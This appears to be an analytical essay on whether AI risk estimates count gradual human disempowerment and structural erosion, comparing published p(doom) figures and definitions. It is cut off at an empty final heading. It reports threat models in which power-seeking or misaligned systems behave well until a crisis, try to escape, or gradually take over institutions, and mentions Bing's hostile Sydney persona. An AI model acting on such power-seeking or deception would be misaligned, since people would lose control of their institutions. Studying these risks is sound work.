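# Counting gradual disempowerment and structural erosion in AI risk estimates

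## What gradual disempowerment is and how it could happen

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its future without any artificial intelligence (AI) system seizing it. People have influence over the economy, the state and culture largely because all three need their work and participation. If AI takes over that work, people could gradually lose that influence, even if nobody plans it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the idea at length and argues that the loss could become permanent and might end in human extinction. Most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI concerns rogue systems that grab power or people who use AI to do great harm. Researchers disagree about whether estimates of the total risk should also include gradual disempowerment.

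In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, an imaginary firm called Hammer Co. makes hammers with human workers, managers and accountants. A technology company starts selling Hammer Bots, which include robots that make hammers faster than people can and AI agents that run the office with little oversight. The owner has known the workers' families for years and wants to keep the staff. Then a competitor buys the bots. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must replace the staff or close.

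Every bot in this story does what its operator asks. The workers lose their wages, along with the power to strike, to leave for a better employer, and to influence other firms through their spending. The owner doesn't gain much freedom either. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a later stage in which a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better business strategy. If this happens in every firm, and armies and ministries also hand decisions to AI because a rival did so first, people could end up with very little say over anything.

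### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition is wider and covers the future of all intelligent life that originates on Earth. The difference may matter a good deal for a future in which AI systems flourish and people do not. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, though people who quote one differ on which outcomes and causes they include.

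Estimates also depend on how people sort the causes. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that analysts had divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, and the clearest cases are malicious, such as making a deepfake to disrupt an election.

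The accident and misuse categories both focus on the last step before the harm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out a great deal. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, which covers how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence by making submarines and mobile missiles easier to track. A state that fears for its weapons has a reason to strike early, and the resulting war need not involve any AI in the fighting.

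Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking what would have prevented the harm. Changing one person's motives or access would have prevented misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer would have prevented an accident. When the risk is structural, changing any one agent leaves it about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the snow. Hammer Co. is a structural case because an owner who refused to buy the bots would only have handed the market to someone else.

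But the three perspectives can apply to a single event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. This was an accident with a structural cause, so anyone who estimates accidents and structural risks separately and then adds them could count it twice.

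### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and his co-authors come from several institutions, among them Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and the Mila institute in Montreal. They posted the paper in January 2025, and a version under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. Their argument makes six claims:

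1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments are at present "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems aligned explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also stay aligned implicitly, because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the outcomes can drift away from what people want.
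4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they could not even sustain themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as machines. In their sense, an economy can be misaligned while every AI system in it is aligned with its operator, and they say explicitly that the drift can happen while each system meets its local goals. Much of the later argument over whether misalignment estimates already cover this outcome comes from these two uses of the word.

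The last step also needs more support than the first three, which describe how institutions work and what happens when they depend less on people. It claims that human influence will go from weaker to almost none, everywhere and permanently. Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome likely if the earlier steps hold and call the loss "effectively irreversible", but they give no probability for it.

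### What ties institutions to people

Kulveit and colleagues mainly emphasise implicit alignment, which they think people undervalue because nobody has seen a society without it. In their plainest example, farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly pursue their own interests supply coffee to strangers because those strangers have money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If machines did the work, most of the money would by default no longer go to workers, and household spending would fall unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

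States need citizens for taxes, military service and the everyday compliance that no government can replace with constant force. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions, because a government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it.

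The tie is looser for culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and stories as variants that compete to spread, some by helping their hosts and others by exploiting them. All of them have needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limited how bad culture could get, though it never guaranteed that culture would be good for people. An ideology that AI systems could carry and spread among themselves would no longer face that limit.

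The closest existing analogy is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other rents and needs little from its population. Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens to pay taxes, and that states which rely on AI to run the economy and the military could become authoritarian too. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to care for citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That does not fit Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal of their oil income on their citizens. These two cases suggest that people can be comfortable and still have little say.

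### Why people would hand over control

On this account nobody needs to want the outcome, because each handover benefits whoever makes it. In the early stage that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, a politician's AI advisers help win an election, and rivals copy these first adopters. Signs that the systems are drifting from human interests might come only later, when officials no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change them.

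Firms have several reasons to prefer AI labour. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, which have few equivalents for AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also expect what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people believe that machines will soon do a job, firms and students have little reason to invest in learning it, so human skill declines before the machines are ready and the belief becomes partly self-fulfilling. The researchers illustrate the transition with a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If wages followed that path, rising pay in the early years would be poor evidence that workers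 were safe.

States have reasons to automate because their military rivals may do so first and because it could save money. AI systems process information without rest and apply policy consistently. They also appeal to rulers because, if the government can control them, they do not form independent power bases, take bribes, or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But a ruler who replaces human officials to avoid disloyalty also removes the people who might have refused an unlawful order.

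People may adopt AI in culture because they like it. AI companions offer unlimited patience and affection, and AI systems can tailor a story or a lesson to one person at low cost. As more conversation and entertainment runs through these systems, people who avoid them become cut off from everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies take time to develop "cultural antibodies" against new hazards, as they slowly did against spam. They give Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, as an early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, news stories followed, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small.

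*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points to a stage before people compete directly with machines, in which people working alone compete with teams of people and assistants. If these teams work faster than people alone, and working with an assistant shifts the values in what they produce, important work could move away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

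### How each loss weakens resistance to the others

A state with a loyal public might restrain a runaway economy, and public opinion might restrain both firms and governments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks would hold, partly because influence between these systems can run in either direction. For decades the tobacco industry used its economic power to influence policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people could do the same, and use those profits to fund further campaigns.

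A remedy in one part of society can also move the problem to another. If the government makes up for lost wages, as seems obvious, by taxing AI firms and distributing the proceeds, people have an income but depend on the state for it, and the state depends on the firms. The government gains leverage over citizens who have lost their economic leverage over it. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over how they understand the world, because it decides what counts as acceptable culture. Strengthening democracy instead would leave the state more exposed to any changes AI has made to culture.

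*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the loss of influence starts in culture. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture leads to distorted politics, then to bad economic regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. If so, the loss would be especially hard to resist, since people whose wants had changed might not want their influence back. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the loss can start in any of the three systems, because similar incentives act on each.

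In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process down. In his view, they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. He thinks people would interpret what is happening, organise against it and fight over it, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive. He concludes that the future could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow, including reversals and sudden breaks.

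This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including limits on AI autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. They argue that firms that keep people rather than replace them with AI fall behind, and that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may find that the most powerful economies are those whose populations have lost the most influence. This argument holds only if competition continues and competitors fail to agree on common limits. If governments could agree on such limits and enforce them, most of the competitive pressure would go away. Jedlička identifies forces that could redirect the process but does not show that they would be strong enough.

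### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment in all three systems. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on capital income, transfers or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions | AI activity bids up the price of land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop making what people need |
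| State | Services improve, crime falls and elections continue, but AI systems draft, interpret and carry out much of the law | The state pursues its own survival, under laws that citizens cannot follow, and treats people as a risk to manage |
| Culture | Human art thrives at the margins, while AI systems produce and select most of what people see | AI systems make culture mainly for each other, or use people in cultural battles that people barely understand |

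The paper's example of relative disempowerment in culture is Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists produce remarkable work with new tools and reach wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The paper concedes that this kind of outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". It is more concerned about the economic case, and says that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell.

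*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a permanent loss of influence as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The second condition matters because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back. The paper expresses human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence). It treats the scale as shorthand and notes that any score involves judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A low score describes people's influence at one time and leaves open whether they could regain it. Most of what anyone could measure early on, such as labour's share of income or the fraction of decisions that AI systems make, is evidence about the score but much weaker evidence about whether the loss could be undone.

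### Structural erosion

Some years after Hammer Co. loses its workforce, nobody in the town can make a hammer. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and come to rely on the AI system, even to repair itself when it fails. The town's loss of skill is a small example of structural erosion, in which many changes, none catastrophic alone, wear down institutions, skills, shared knowledge and resilience.

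Kasirzadeh develops the idea furthest. In the usual "decisive" view, a single event, such as the arrival of a hostile superintelligence, brings catastrophe, and its effects spread everywhere at once. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society, and these build up and worsen one another through the connections between the parts. Over time they weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

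Her worked example, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and household devices give attackers a way in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which a society in better condition might have survived, hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they read or who governs them, so governments cannot restore order or coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

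Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would last, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for simulations and for monitoring of critical thresholds, but she leaves it to other work to find those thresholds. So people estimating the risk still have no agreed point at which erosion becomes catastrophe, even if they accept her hypothesis.

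Jedlička treats her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues as one class. Both are slow, but they differ in what happens to institutions. Under erosion, markets, governments and public debate work worse and worse until some shock sets off a visible breakdown. Under disempowerment, they may work better than ever by ordinary measures, with growing output and less crime, while serving people less. This needs no shock and may not happen on any identifiable day. A society could go through both, and people who have lost their skills and their trust in each other are probably easier to sideline.

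Erosion also overlaps more with risks that forecasters already name. The storm in 2040 includes engineered pathogens, disinformation campaigns and a major cyberattack, all of which an estimate of misuse might cover. Kasirzadeh adds that these would happen in a world that is already weakened.

### Two earlier accounts

Kulveit and colleagues drew on older work, including Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the slow one, machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, and the measures gradually diverge from what people care about. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies earn profits by manipulating their customers. People get richer for a while, thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is going. Christiano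 calls this "going out with a whimper". In the other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that is useful to them, then fail together during a crisis.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories of AI disaster in which no single human or AI agency is the cause. In the main one, companies automate their management, begin to trade mostly with other automated companies, and form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Goods become cheap and plentiful, regulators cannot keep up, and the web eventually uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. He calls such a process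 robust and agent-agnostic because it tends to run its course whoever carries out the steps. Critch connects this to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, adding that competitive pressure corrects for individual acts of resistance, much as a group walking to a restaurant gets there even if one member wanders off.

### The dispute over counting

People who say that risk estimates leave these outcomes out can cite how the field has described its subject. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that by catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", which excludes an accumulation of smaller harms. Kulveit and colleagues found that discussion centred on deliberate misuse and on misaligned systems that act abruptly. Someone who considers only those two scenarios when asked for a p(doom) will give a number that leaves out slow losses. But Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included the gradual erosion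 of human values by evolutionary pressures. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that a growing number of scholars do not think of catastrophe as a single decisive event, so each estimate has to be checked separately for the omission.

One objection to counting the slow loss is that it is not specific to AI. Companies lobbied against the public interest long before machine learning, and Christiano remarks that the early stages of his slow story do not look so different from this. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that cultures are drifting towards catastrophic (though not necessarily existential) harm because the forces that once weeded out bad cultures have weakened, a process that does not need AI. On this view, an estimate of AI risk should include only what AI adds. Kulveit and colleagues would say that AI adds the decisive part, since even the worst governments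 of the past needed people.

Others doubt that the outcome is a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours mentions futures in which people are happy in a society run by benevolent AI systems, or in which humanity decides to leave the world to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. A forecaster who would welcome such futures should not count them in p(doom), however little influence people have in them. 80,000 Hours still worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse, for instance to systems with no conscious experience.

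The reply that most complicates the arithmetic is that estimates already count the loss under another name. Christiano presents both of his stories as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. A forecaster thinking of his slow story may therefore have already counted it as misalignment. 80,000 Hours, which takes gradual disempowerment seriously, says that it is difficult to disentangle from the risk of power-seeking AI. The Hammer Co. story also leaves open whether people could avoid the outcome by seeing it coming. If the AI systems really served their users, some users would presumably ask where all this was heading, and a good adviser would tell them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that knowing would not be enough, because the owner of Hammer Co. knew what the bots would do to the town and had to buy them anyway.

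## What researchers' own risk estimates include

Whether a published estimate covers a slow loss of influence depends on the outcome, causes and time period it includes. A 10% chance that rogue AI kills everyone by 2050 differs in all three from a 10% chance that people lose their influence for any reason by 2500. These details usually appear in a definition or footnote away from the number, and people who quote the number tend to omit them.

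### Which causes count

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power nobody intended them to have. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It covers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

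Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Probability that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
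| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

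The probabilities in the second column are Carlsmith's, as is the total, which he rounds to 5%. The other two columns follow by arithmetic.

The Hammer Co. example fails the fourth premise of this chain, if not an earlier one, because its bots never seek power that their operators did not intend. The town's loss therefore cannot count towards the 5%, however bad it gets. For the fourth premise, Carlsmith also suggests a threshold of more than a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. An economy that hands its decisions to machines because each handover is profitable might never record any damage, since its output would be growing.

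The last column shows where a slow loss could go uncounted. Carlsmith puts 31% of his probability on worlds where people can build very capable systems and want to, and where making them safe is not much harder than making them dangerous. These are close to the worlds that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Another 13% covers worlds where APS systems are possible but people have no strong reason to build them, perhaps because specialised tools that don't plan can do most of the work. Those tools could take people's jobs too. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover any of these worlds, and he doesn't claim that they are safe. He says in a footnote that he leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, or where some other form of misalignment leads to catastrophe. A reader who gave a slow loss a one-in-ten chance in the 31% alone would add about three percentage points to a total of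 five.

He suggests adding one or two percentage points to the 5%, but only for power-seeking scenarios that don't exactly fit the premises, such as someone deploying a system by accident.

Carlsmith restricts what causes the loss, but a slow loss can still qualify. He doesn't assume a sudden jump in capabilities or a single dominant system. Many misaligned systems could compete and trade with each other, and he notes that they could gain power largely by peaceful means, including by selling useful goods and services. This could look a lot like Critch's production web. It would count in Carlsmith's estimate only if the systems were seeking power that nobody meant to give them, rather than just doing their jobs. An observer at the time might find it very hard to tell which was happening.

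Readers also can't apply his more hopeful numbers to the slow case. He thinks the chain may break at the fourth or fifth premise partly because people would see "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie or try to escape, and developers and governments would respond. When every system does what its operator asks, there may be no such incidents.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They are philosophers, and they ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

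- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Someone who gives each a 10% chance of working gets about 66%, and someone who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Both people are hypothetical, and the gap between their results shows how quickly moderate disagreements compound. The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that if the two plateaus together have at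 most an 80% chance of saving us, anyone who wants to keep the total below 5% must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75% of the time.

The two methods treat futures nobody thought about differently. In Carlsmith's chain, such a future breaks one of the premises and so adds nothing to the risk. In the survival-story calculation, it is not one of the four ways to survive, so it should count as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could add a category for other ways of surviving and subtract the chance that something unrelated to AI destroys humanity.

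Their estimate formally includes gradual disempowerment. They list gradual economic disempowerment alongside military weapons and an engineered virus as a possible means of destruction, without comparing how likely each is. But they doubt alignment, one of the four stories, because AI systems and people may compete for resources and because people plan to control the systems. They doubt oversight, another of the stories, because no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable. A reader who uses these arguments to estimate the probability of alignment will be thinking about hostile goals. If the systems do what they are told, that reader will probably count the future as one where humanity survives, even if people are on course to lose everything that gave them influence.

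The technical plateau has a similar gap. Cappelen and colleagues define it strongly enough to rule out AI that could destroy humanity through terrorist misuse or by going rogue, but AI that could do neither might still be good enough to replace most workers. They say that if progress did stop at a plateau, safety research should turn to "less dramatic risks", such as misinformation and enfeeblement. Their definition therefore allows for gradual disempowerment, but the numbers a reader would naturally supply mostly exclude it.

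### Which outcomes count

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four things people might mean by doom. The first is extinction, and the second is near-extinction, in which the population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. The third is a loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. The fourth is a loss of control, in which AI systems govern people politically, though people may keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The estimate includes all of these except the loss of control.

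This definition seems to include only part of gradual disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would count as a loss of autonomy or worse, while relative disempowerment, where people stay comfortable, looks more like the loss of control that the estimate excludes. The boundary is unclear, because a population with no political control has arguably lost control of its destiny as well. Cappelen and colleagues say that readers may substitute their own definitions and that a stricter notion of doom makes it less probable. By the same reasoning, a reader who considers the permanent loss of political control a catastrophe should arrive at a higher estimate.

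*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sets a threshold much closer to extinction. It covers omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, and has one category for omnicide that nobody intended and four for omnicide intended by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest one, so the categories don't overlap. The taxonomy defines what a risk estimate could cover but doesn't provide an estimate.

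Their example of unintended omnicide is a story of gradual disempowerment. Language models take over business correspondence, and robots become common as assistants and then as friends. Some jurisdictions grant the robots legal rights. Politicians promise to rubber-stamp their AI advisers' recommendations, and the economy improves. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce, and people soon become a minority of consumers and then of voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, which are more profitable than farms, replace them. People protest, but they have nothing to bargain with, and most of those who are left starve.

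Everything in this story before the famine falls outside the taxonomy. If the machines had kept a few farms going, and people had lived on as a well-fed minority with no say in anything, Critch and Tsimerman would have had nothing to classify. They exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case that is a conceptual or moral failing. They also set aside every other ethical problem with AI, except where it plays a part in one of the stories. The omission of birth rates matters because a society that no longer needed people, and gave them very pleasant alternatives to raising children, could run out of people without killing anyone.

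Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, even if nobody dies, but only when power-seeking AI causes it. Critch and Tsimerman allow almost any cause as long as almost everyone dies. Neither definition includes a future in which people live comfortably but lose their influence without any rogue AI.

### Dates, and old numbers

Carlsmith's estimate of "about 5%" covers the period up to 2070, while the "at least 5%" from Cappelen and colleagues covers the next few thousand years. A 5% risk over five decades is far more alarming than the same risk over several millennia. The time horizon matters even more for a slow loss of influence than for a sudden one. If people gave up their influence over three generations, the process might be well under way in 2070 but not yet permanent, so it would not be counted in an estimate that ends that year. A horizon of thousands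 of years leaves plenty of time for the process to finish. It also makes survival harder in other ways, since a ban on dangerous research would have to hold for all that time.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is also out of date. He published it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Changing only the first two of his six premises to certainties would raise the product to about 10%, though he may have reached his new estimate another way.

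Carlsmith's own tests suggest that his exact figure meant little. When he used low or high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations stood out to him. One reviewer of the report put the risk at more than 77%. Carlsmith and this reviewer were answering essentially the same question, with the same outcome and causes, so definitions can explain very little of the gap between their estimates.

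### From 2.6% to 80%

Two other estimates are even further apart, and they also use different definitions of doom. A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts p(doom) at 2.6%. The 2025 book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, puts doom at 70% to 80%.

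The reviewer multiplies the chances that each of five safeguards fails:

- a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training doesn't align them
- a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss
- an 80% chance that the AI would then be able to kill or disempower everyone

The product is 2.6%, which the reviewer calls p(doom) and defines as only the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The same review separately gives about an 8% chance of AI "being used" to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two don't overlap, they add up to about 10.6%, or about four times the reviewer's p(doom).

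It isn't clear that the 8% includes gradual disempowerment either. The phrase "using AI to cause a catastrophe" fits a coup or an engineered plague better than a decline that nobody intended. The reviewer also thinks most of the value at stake would be lost in a different way, in futures that are much worse than they could have been, but gives no estimate for those. Quoting the 2.6% as the reviewer's overall view of AI risk leaves out what the reviewer considers the larger part of the problem.

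Duvenaud gave his figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked him to divide the risk between a sudden loss of control and a gradual one. Duvenaud began by defining doom as a world in 2100 where "almost everything that I value has been destroyed". People might not literally be dead, he said. They might survive as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He then gave 70% to 80% for the whole of it and never made the division. (Christiano is one of the few people who have published separate figures for different bad outcomes.)

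Wiblin's summary of the interview describes doom as the destruction of "much of what humanity values". This is a milder outcome than the one Duvenaud described, and it refers to humanity's values rather than his own. A reader who saw only the summary might think Duvenaud gives a 70% to 80% chance to something less than near-total loss.

The 70% to 80% figure also includes futures in which alignment fails, although most of the interview is about what happens if it succeeds. Just before giving the number, Duvenaud said that he was still very worried about ordinary loss of control. He thinks the most likely future goes some way down the gradual path, and then either alignment fails or somebody or something takes over much faster. The figure therefore covers sudden takeovers, slow losses, and slow losses that make a takeover easier, so it can't serve as an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone.

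Wiblin then asked how far the estimate would fall if Duvenaud thought a dynamic future full of intelligent beings was good, even if he didn't find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%, the chance that one stable power takes over and locks in mostly bad values. He expected the same events in both answers. He expects competition to replace people with something more competitive, and at least 60 points of his original estimate depend on whether that counts as a disaster.

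Duvenaud and the reviewer disagree more than their final estimates, 5% to 10% and about 10.6%, suggest. Duvenaud's second answer is further from the reviewer's question than his first, because the reviewer counts it as doom when misaligned AI disempowers everyone, however well the AI does afterwards. A fairer comparison would ask both of them how likely it is that AI, by any route, leaves nearly everyone dead or permanently powerless by 2100. The reviewer's answer might be around 10%, or somewhat higher if "the near future" ends well before then. Duvenaud's would probably stay above 50%, since most of what he fears is a future where something else has replaced people and left them powerless.

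On that reading, widening the reviewer's list of causes closes about 8 points of a gap of roughly 70. Some of the rest could come from differing definitions, because the reviewer gives no probability for "suboptimal futures", which may include worlds where Duvenaud would say almost everything he values is gone. But most of it is a real difference in belief. The reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that current training methods will avoid catastrophic misalignment without any special effort. Duvenaud thinks competition will probably win at the highest level, since every past empire that tried to lock in its values has failed. Wiblin told him he had the opposite intuition and expected either one group to take over or the strongest powers to negotiate a division of resources. Duvenaud replied that his intuitions on this were very weak and that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

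### Two definitions in one number

The definition behind an estimate can also change partway through the calculation. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (June 2025), Robins tried to set out every assumption behind his view of the risk. His sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), gives the earlier figure as 3.38%, but the new figure is at least five times as high as either. His model's estimate of the risk rose only from about 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 he had divided the model's estimate by more than ten to allow for his biases and for other people's views. He now thinks this was a mistake and makes a much smaller adjustment.

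His model consists of eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason not to expect doom if true. The most relevant to gradual disempowerment is that people will "enjoy peace" once they have aligned superintelligent AI. Robins largely accepts this claim. He expects an aligned superintelligence to make life vastly better for most of humanity, and he leaves the question of whose values it would serve to a later post. He worries about locking in a future that is merely okay, but he treats this as separate from doom, so a comfortable but permanent loss of influence would probably not count as doom.

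Robins says that doom can mean only extinction, or can also include outcomes that make human life permanently much worse, such as a stable dictatorship, and that people should say which they mean. He then averages two estimates that measure different things. He gives 40% of the weight to his own estimate of 42.22%, and 60% to the median estimate of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They gave a median chance of 0.88% that AI causes an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The weighted average is 17.42%.

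The superforecasters' outcome is a weaker condition than extinction, as Robins says, because it requires far fewer deaths. But it is stricter than the broad meaning of doom, which does not require any. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would not meet the condition, and neither would a world where people had quietly lost all their influence. More than half of the weight in Robins's estimate therefore goes to a number that excludes all losses that involve no deaths.

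## What surveys and forecasting panels asked

Robins's figure is one person's calculation, but people also quote surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers, so leaving gradual disempowerment out of the survey questions would also leave it out of much public discussion. The largest of these surveys includes it, at least on paper, because its question covers any permanent and severe loss of human power that AI might cause. Some other panels excluded slow losses by counting only deaths or by setting a deadline that a slow process could easily miss.

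### A question wide enough for slow losses

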